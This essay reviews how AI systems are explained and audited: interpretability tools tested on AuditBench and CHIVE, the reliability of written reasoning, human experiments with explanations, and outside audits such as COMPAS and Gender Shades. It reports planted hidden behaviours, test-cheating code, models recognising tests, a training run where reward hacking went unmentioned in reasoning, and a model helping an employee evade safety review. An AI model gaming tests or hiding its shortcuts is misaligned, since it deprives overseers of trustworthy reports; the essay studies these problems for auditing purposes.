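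These techniques count as "black-box" because they don't require looking inside the model, but they do require control over the format of its input, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A member of the public is therefore closer to the 35.5% figure than to the 58.0% figure.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, but not natural-language autoencoders. Another was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into the words they would produce. The remaining two used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model's replies in some direction, for example towards honesty. The average effect of giving the investigator one of these tools, compared with chat alone, depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour:

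| | Target learned from documents | Target learned from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on rewritten replies | up 6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | changed by less than 1 point |
| Also trained against its own admissions | down 3.5 points | down 3.8 points |

These averages slightly understate how well the better tools did, because they include honesty steering, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Steering often made models report faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued. Activation oracles did better than ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Overall, sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model. Even where white-box tools helped most, the best black-box tools helped more. Nothing worked well on the hardest models, where no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

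Sheshadri and colleagues write that they don't know which kind of model in the table is most like a commercial chatbot with a fault that nobody planted. Someone who tested a tool only on the easiest kind could become far too confident in it.

### A clue and an investigator who misses it

The averages conceal some large effects. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user brought up specific legislation. On one of the easier models, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chat. With a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features about AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 of 16, and with an activation oracle in 14. (Two of the black-box tools got 15.)

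Even when a tool produces a good clue, the investigator may still fail, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One planted behaviour was cheating at impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder came very close, picking out features about the format of competitive programming problems. But the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried the specific situation that would have exposed the cheating.

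The investigator often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the attempts where it could make the target continue raw text, it never did so. In another condition, it could read summaries of test conversations between the target and an automated auditing program called Petri. It then asked about a third as many questions of its own, and it devoted half of those attempts to ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. It did slightly worse with the summaries than without them (30.9%).

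AuditBench tests how well a tool works when one fairly weak investigator uses it. A human expert, or a stronger AI model, might get much more out of a sparse autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The results may also overstate how well the tools work, because brief training on one narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout a model's training might be harder to detect.

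### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test the tools on faults that had arisen by themselves. They needed another way to find the right answers, so they edited the model's input and ran it again. Their procedure is called CHIVE, and AI models carry out almost all of it:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
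2. An AI model reads the answers, picks out something unexpected, and writes a yes/no question that identifies it.
3. An AI investigator thinks of possible causes. It tests each one by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new answers and counting how often the behaviour occurs. A thorough investigation includes 10 to 15 such edits.
4. A judge, also an AI model, checks whether the experiments support the investigator's conclusion.

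A user asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

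The investigator also ruled out some other causes. The error rate was still about 93% with the function isolated from the rest of the code. Adding a comment that stated exactly what the two inputs did reduced it only to 73%, and using names like "upper" and "lower" gave 57%. The words "max" and "min" evidently suggest a range so strongly that the model's summary contradicts its own correct working. This is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues wanted for loan applicants, but this one has been checked on 30 fresh answers.

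Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It worked either from the text alone or with up to five uses of one of the three tools.

They scored the predictions by taking one edit that had worked and one that had not, and asking how often Opus gave the higher probability to the one that had worked. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. On 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, the scores were:

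| What Opus could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, including for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654. Varying how much of the tools' output the predictor could see didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. The researchers were not hoping for a bad result, since Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and all three co-authors worked on natural-language autoencoders.

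### Why the tools didn't help

The tools sometimes improved Opus's predictions. In one case, a user had pasted in code that a program had reconstructed from finished software, and Gemma wrongly explained the fragment "*&a5" as a trick to stop the compiler optimising the code. Opus first estimated a 25% chance that Gemma would make the same mistake if shown the fragment alone. It raised its estimate to 72% after reading the natural-language autoencoder's passages, which were all about preventing optimisation and didn't mention reconstructed code. Gemma did repeat the mistake, apparently because it had memorised the association between the fragment and preventing optimisation.

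In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. This was Opus's first hypothesis, but it switched to the wrong answer because the autoencoder's passages were about famous streamers, and xqc is one.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. An AI judge found an explicit statement of the cause in the natural-language autoencoder's output for 3 of the 479 cases in which the edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were common, but Opus could have got most of them by reading the conversation.

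This may also explain why the tools do better in auditing games. In one game, a model has learned to keep a particular word secret. An investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, which is very likely the secret. The natural behaviour that CHIVE studies is caused by something in the conversation, such as the names "max" and "min", so there is no unexpected concept to find.

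This result has limits. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. CHIVE also selects behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and nobody needs an interpretability tool for those. Developers want the tools for questions like whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, when nothing in its output mentions testing. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but think that failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for questions without them. That seems right, although the failure would be more worrying if the harder questions were also about causes in the prompt.

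### What two dollars can buy

A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the AI models that run it: $0.20 to find the behaviour, $0.96 to investigate it and $0.75 to check the conclusion. A less thorough version costs about $0.90. Karvonen and colleagues also got successful investigations from a model for less than a tenth of the price of their main one.

These figures leave out the cost of running the target, which the researchers ran on their own machines but an outsider would have to pay for. Fifteen edits with 30 answers each make 450 answers, or at most 225,000 tokens at the study's limit of 500 tokens per answer. At $25 per million tokens, the price the researchers paid for their investigator's output, the answers would add at most about $5.60. The prompts would cost extra.

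This is good news for people with only black-box access. Suppose a union suspects that a chatbot gives worse advice about sick pay when the question is in Polish. It can ask the same questions in both languages, collect 30 answers to each version and compare them, at little cost. This fits the theoretical work of Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that repeated queries can answer some questions that feature attributions can't. The method requires someone who can set up the software and a chatbot that doesn't change during the test.

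It also works only for the parts of the input that the reader can change. In one of CHIVE's cases, a model helped an employee get around safety review and legal oversight. The cause was a line in the model's standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A researcher could delete that line and watch the behaviour change, and the deployer could do so in minutes, but a chatbot's users can't.

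The benefits applicant is even worse off, since she can't send the office's system anything. Suppose the caseworkers use a language model to summarise claimants' files, and she thinks her foreign name has made her summary sound suspicious. The office could change the name and generate the summary another 30 times for a few dollars. At that price, it would struggle to argue that running the check for her is too expensive.

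### The case for the tools

Defenders of interpretability tools can point to the auditing games, including the easier half of the document-trained models in AuditBench, and to discoveries in real models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the natural-language autoencoder, used it to investigate why a model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. They traced this to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another case, a model received a wrong result from a calculator but gave the right answer, which it had already computed while processing the question.

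Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool was needed to think of these causes. They described four of the published cases to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model had the right cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the claim that the tools come up with ideas nobody would otherwise have had, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. The tools could still help an investigator choose between plausible guesses, including when the cause lies in the training data and editing the prompt can't settle the question.

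Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A company's decision to use a tool is weaker evidence that it works than a measured success rate. But a monitor's task is easier than that of the predictor in CHIVE, because it only has to flag conversations that deserve a closer look, not identify the cause.

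One argument for reading a model's internals doesn't depend on how good the present tools are. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that tests of behaviour are not robust to a model that behaves well in order to deceive its testers. If such a model never slips during the test, only its internals could reveal the deception. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that partial or mistaken understanding of a model can create false confidence.

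*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. The researchers were specialists working on a small problem without time pressure. A court or regulator that received two such accounts of a chatbot would have no obvious way to choose between them. Lan and colleagues want interpretability findings to be open to audit before anyone relies on them for safety.

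### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This seems to be the most readable thing about them because it is already in words and needs no special tool. It does carry information. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test on a model that wrote out its reasoning, predictions from the text alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the main test.

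A model's written reasons for its choices can be wrong. One prompt listed 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 answers and gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 answers.

Training can make this worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of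 reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who had judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. An outside auditor can't tell from a model's reasoning whether a developer has followed such a policy, and would need to see the training records.

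Even without such mistakes, written reasoning may be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Each company published these findings about its own models, which makes the findings easier to believe.

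People can also ask a chatbot afterwards why it gave an answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". When the hint changed the answer of a small model, Qwen3-8B, the model's explanation mentioned the hint only 9% of the time. Training on the results of CHIVE experiments made models much better at predicting which edits would change their answers. But a different model trained on the same results predicted the first model's changes just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings, or that its account of itself deserves more trust than a guess by another model that has read the same conversation.

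### What two laboratories now aim for

For years the most ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer a whole model by identifying all of its parts and explaining how they produce its behaviour. Two leading teams have now moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues announced in December 2025 that the Google DeepMind team had spent the past year switching to problems it could work on directly, with tests of whether a method was useful.

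In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, the team's leader, gives some of the reasons for the pivot. His team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first they tried to improve scores for how well the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations, but Nanda doubts that they learned much from that. They made more progress once they applied the autoencoders to specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but much simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Orgad and colleagues cite a similar result from the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and further training often controlled a model's output better than interpretability methods did.

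Nanda's favourite interpretability success used almost no theory. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model was recognising the tests. The researchers subtracted the activations for prompts like "you are talking to a real user" from those for prompts like "you're in a test", and used the difference to suppress the recognition. They could then run the tests properly without having to understand the rest of the model.

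Anthropic's own team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wants interpretability to help establish the causes of such incidents and explain them to the public. For now, the people who examine Claude's internals after an incident are often Anthropic employees.

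Casper and colleagues argued that white-box access might let auditors gather evidence that a problem is absent, and a complete explanation of a model would be the best evidence of that kind. Nanda now thinks that fully reverse-engineering a model to prove it contains no deception is too narrow a goal. An auditor who examines a chatbot's internals in the next few years may well find grounds for suspicion, but probably won't be able to certify that there are none.

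## Experiments on people who are given explanations

People affected by an AI system are more likely to get an explanation than access to its internals. The explanation might be a letter from the benefits office or the reasons a chatbot adds to its answer. Across experiments on thousands of people, explanations barely improved decisions on average, and some made people more confident without making them more accurate.

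An explanation could help with one task and be useless for others. A claimant who is told by letter that one fewer missed appointment would have spared her an investigation might use that explanation to predict how the office will score her next year, to catch an error in her record, or to contest the decision. To contest it, she also needs to know where to appeal and needs somebody at the office to reply. Experiments tend to measure prediction and error-catching, which a researcher can score in a few minutes.

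### The usual experiment

A researcher recruits a few hundred people online and gives them a task, such as judging whether a review is positive. Everyone gets advice from the same AI system, but a random half also see an explanation of the advice. The researcher then counts how often people give the right answer (accuracy) and how often they follow the system's advice (reliance). Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

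Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure, because explanations can raise it without making people better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations make people follow its advice 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 4 right answers and lose 1, so their accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanations would not change their accuracy.

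### Too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, which was a weighted sum like the benefits office's points system. Only some participants could see the weights. Some had a model with two factors (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. The models' predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

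The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and those given a model guessed each of its predictions before seeing it. People who could see the weights of the two-factor model guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people given an eight-factor black-box model, even though on ordinary apartments they would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

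The researchers also included apartments that the model got badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model did worse than people without one, and seeing the weights made their estimates even worse. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had nearly the same results.

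This is surprising, because the weight that caused the mistake was on the screen. People probably had too much to look at and overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In a third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

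Rudin argues for simple models because people can check them. These experiments don't contradict that, but they show that people given a readable model may not check it. A professional auditor with a free afternoon might do much better than an online worker earning $2.50. A note that a file is unusual might help the caseworkers at the benefits office more than a printout of the model's weights.

### Advice with reasons and advice without

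Early studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people, so explanations could raise people's accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

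Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone who got the AI's advice also saw how confident it was, and some saw an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted the words that mattered most in a review or, for a logic question, gave a short argument written by a researcher.

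With the AI's advice and a confidence score, people got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When they also saw an explanation, they got 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations of the AI's choice raised accuracy by 5% in the cases where the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes anyway, and may have learned to trust the AI less.

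Haag's later paper, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), pooled experiments from 27 articles, all of which had people sort cases into categories. It measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On this measure, people given AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people given the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person given explanations would outscore a random person given only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

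Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies with the most serious methodological problems and only 0.05 in the soundest ones, which could easily be due to chance. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactual explanations an effect of −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation could also be due to chance.

One defence of explanations is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. They compared the performance of people working with an AI to that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did worse (−0.31) when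 people had explanations but no feedback, and seemed to do better (+0.3) when they had both.

The second figure rests on only 24 results and has a range of −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Berger and colleagues also acknowledge that no study had randomly given feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Bansal and colleagues told their participants the right answer after each case. Those participants outperformed the AI, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but they did no better with explanations than with the confidence score alone. So feedback may well help without the explanations contributing anything.

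Caseworkers at a benefits office also get little feedback. They learn whether a flagged claimant committed fraud only after an investigation, perhaps months later, and never learn about the claimants nobody investigated.

### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots now explain their answers without being asked. These explanations usually argue that the answer is correct rather than describe how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions after reading a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

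| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether its answer was right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, and lowered the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. I think that drop is the most worrying result in the study, because asking another question is the easiest way to discover a mistake.

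Other experiments have found the same gap between confidence and accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) looked at ways of presenting explanations, including a chat where people could ask questions about them. It suggests that over-reliance increased partly because people's understanding and trust increased.

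In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a slightly different question. The volunteers then tried again with the model's explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from having a second try.

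The volunteers' notes help explain the result. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also answered the new question, but sometimes a plausible detail misled people. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that persuades people without showing them what the model will do.

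### Making the answer easier to check

Defenders of explanations reply that people will check an AI's advice if checking is easy enough. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied on an AI less when verifying its recommendation took less effort than solving the problem themselves. On this view, a good explanation makes mistakes easy to find.

Kim and colleagues' results partly support this. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but most of that benefit disappeared when participants also saw an explanation. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click, although people who click may be more careful in general.

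Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

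The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which again used LSAT questions. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its prediction corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while people who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. They also agreed with more of its right answers (89.2%, up from 62.5%). Their overall accuracy would therefore be about 73%, compared with just under half for people who saw only the prediction. The explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, although people still left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected.

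One possible reason is that readers can check the argument for a logic question using only the question itself, but they can't work out a fact such as the population of Brazil by reasoning. That can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Those explanations were at most two sentences long, and perhaps a fuller argument gives readers more to find fault with.

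An easier remedy is to have the model state its uncertainty. In the 2024 experiments on long explanations, people's confidence fell when the explanation included "I am not sure". This helps only if the model expresses uncertainty about the answers it tends to get wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which information about a model's uncertainty reduced over-reliance or helped people notice unreliable advice.

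### The person who gets the letter

Most of these participants, like caseworkers, had advice from a machine and had to make a decision that was not about themselves. A refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject, because somebody has already made a decision about her.

Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, report that explanation tools were not serving people like her. Citing an earlier study of how organisations used these tools, they write that developers used them to debug their own models, and that much of the research had yet to reach users, regulators or anyone else outside. Since then, chatbots have made explanations something outsiders read routinely. But Bhatt and colleagues wanted explanations that would let people understand an outcome and contest it if necessary, and a chatbot's argument for its answer is not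 that kind of explanation.

A letter could fail because people can't follow it. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021) discusses a "confusion effect", in which extra information about a system makes readers understand it less well. The first two apartment experiments suggest the same effect, since people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. A benefits office might therefore inform claimants better by listing the two factors that mattered in a refusal than by listing every factor. To find out, it would have to ask claimants what the letter meant, because an online worker's skill at pricing apartments is a poor guide to whether a claimant can understand an official notice.

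Counterfactual explanations should suit applicants best, because they describe what would have changed the outcome. Haag's figure of −0.02 doesn't refute this, since it measures how well people classify cases, and a claimant wants to know what to do next. But acting on a counterfactual takes resources. Bhatt and colleagues brought together 33 people from companies, charities and universities, who discussed software that rejects apartment rental applications. The participants expected brokers and experienced applicants to use the explanations to improve their next application, while already disadvantaged people kept being rejected. If they are right, giving everyone honest explanations could widen the gap between applicants. This was a prediction by experts, though, and they thought testing it would require working with the people affected.

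People with sight loss may not be able to read an explanation at all. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that had tested explanations on users, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. The most common methods, SHAP and LIME, usually present their results as charts, which a screen reader can't read aloud unless somebody has added a description.

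Peixoto and colleagues also built a traffic-prediction program that worked with screen readers and tested it with two blind people and one with low vision. All three found the simplified explanations easier to understand than the detailed ones. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and had trouble picturing a table even when the software read out its row headings. Three people are too few to settle much, and the scenario concerned a traffic manager at work rather than somebody refused a service. Even so, a benefits office could already start using paragraphs instead of complex charts in its explanations.

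### What a real refusal adds

People whose claims are refused may be able to do more with an explanation than laboratory experiments suggest. Participants who priced strangers' apartments knew only what was on the screen, whereas a claimant knows her own life. If the letter says she missed two appointments and she missed one, she can see the mistake at once. She also has much more reason to read carefully than a participant who is paid a few dollars and has no stake in the apartment.

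In other ways, participants have an easier task than claimants. Bansal and colleagues only kept participants who passed a screening test, and for the logic questions only 35% of recruits passed it and finished the task. The benefits office can't screen its claimants, some of whom will read the letter in their second language, or while they are ill or about to lose their home. Claimants who spot a mistake also have to persuade the organisation that made it, while participants only have to type a different answer.

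A convincing refusal letter could make things worse. Kim and colleagues found that people who read an explanation were much less inclined to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong. If claimants react the same way to a well-written refusal, the office would receive fewer appeals and might conclude that its decisions had improved.

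## Tests of deployed systems by researchers and journalists outside them

A claimant who gets a refusal letter learns about one decision, but researchers and journalists can collect and compare thousands, often without help from the organisation that made them. This work is good at showing that a system treats one group worse than another, but much less good at showing why, because the testers usually have black-box access or less.

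### Four ways to test from outside

One method is to send a system pairs of inputs that differ in a single trait. Economists tested employers this way long before researchers tested software with it. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, giving each a white-sounding or black-sounding name at random. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused nearly all of that gap. But a name can also suggest social class, so the experiment doesn't show whether employers were reacting only to race.

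Comparing pairs of single inputs doesn't work well for a system that responds to a person's history, such as a video feed, so researchers set up automated accounts and give each one a history. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 such experiments with new accounts in three American states for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). Accounts that had started by watching Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that had started with Democratic ones. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in likes, views and followers, but it could have come from a design choice, from how the system learns, or from something they couldn't measure. The accounts were also run by scripts, which don't watch videos the way people do.

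Data donated by real users avoids that last problem. Volunteers download their own records from a service and pass them to researchers. Diakopoulos argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that this gives a more realistic picture of a feed than simulated users can, and makes the method harder for the company to attack. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their records don't show what the system would have given them if they had been somebody else. Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed the second problem in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2023) by combining the two methods. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, then had the accounts follow YouTube's recommendations. The videos the accounts watched were less partisan than the ones the real people went on to choose.

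Scraping means using software to copy public web pages in bulk. It has become more important as companies have closed their research tools. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter withdrew free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later. Scraping can show what a company displays to everyone, but not private conversations with a chatbot or unpublished data such as fraud scores. It can also carry legal risks. Boutopoulou, who led a British report on the subject, concludes that researchers need scraping, donation and a legal route to company data together, since each reaches data that the others miss.

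### A risk score in Florida

The most famous outside test of a scoring system relied on public records. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk score that Rudin later compared with a list of three rules. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them were charged with new crimes within two years.

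| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new charges, share scored medium or high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those with new charges, share scored low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored medium or high risk, share with new charges | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled risky. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the third row in reply. A medium or high score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, so the company considered the score fair.

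Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova explained how this was possible in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2016), with a formula that follows from the definitions:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If p differs between two groups, a score that makes mistakes can't have the same v, c and false alarm rate for both groups, though it can match some of the three.

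The benefits office would face the same problem. Suppose 50 of 100 claimants in one group made false claims, as did 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the fraud score flags 60% of those who made false claims, and 60% of the people it flags made one. In the first group it flags 30 guilty people and 20 honest ones, so 40% of the honest claimants are flagged. In the second it flags 12 guilty people and 8 honest ones, so only 10% of the honest claimants are flagged. An honest person in the first group has good reason to call this unfair, while a caseworker who reads the scores might see nothing wrong with them, and further testing can't settle which of them is using the right measure.

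The figures for p are also somewhat suspect because they count new charges, which depend partly on where the police look.

ProPublica published its data, so other people could check the work. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein found that the newsroom had applied its two-year cutoff incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data. The error made reoffending look more common than it was and inflated the third row of the table, but it didn't affect the false alarm rates that had made the story famous.

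The cause of the difference in scores is less clear. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race. Angwin and colleagues estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later conduct. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2018) that this estimate relied on a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses age. When they modelled age differently, they found no clear sign that the score depended on race other than through age and criminal history. They couldn't be certain either, because the formula was secret and they lacked most of the inputs.

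### Naming companies and testing them again

Software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph is easier to test, because anyone can buy access and the right answers are known. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products got between 6% and 12% of the photographs wrong overall, but their error rates differed greatly between groups.

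Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named.

| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
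| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

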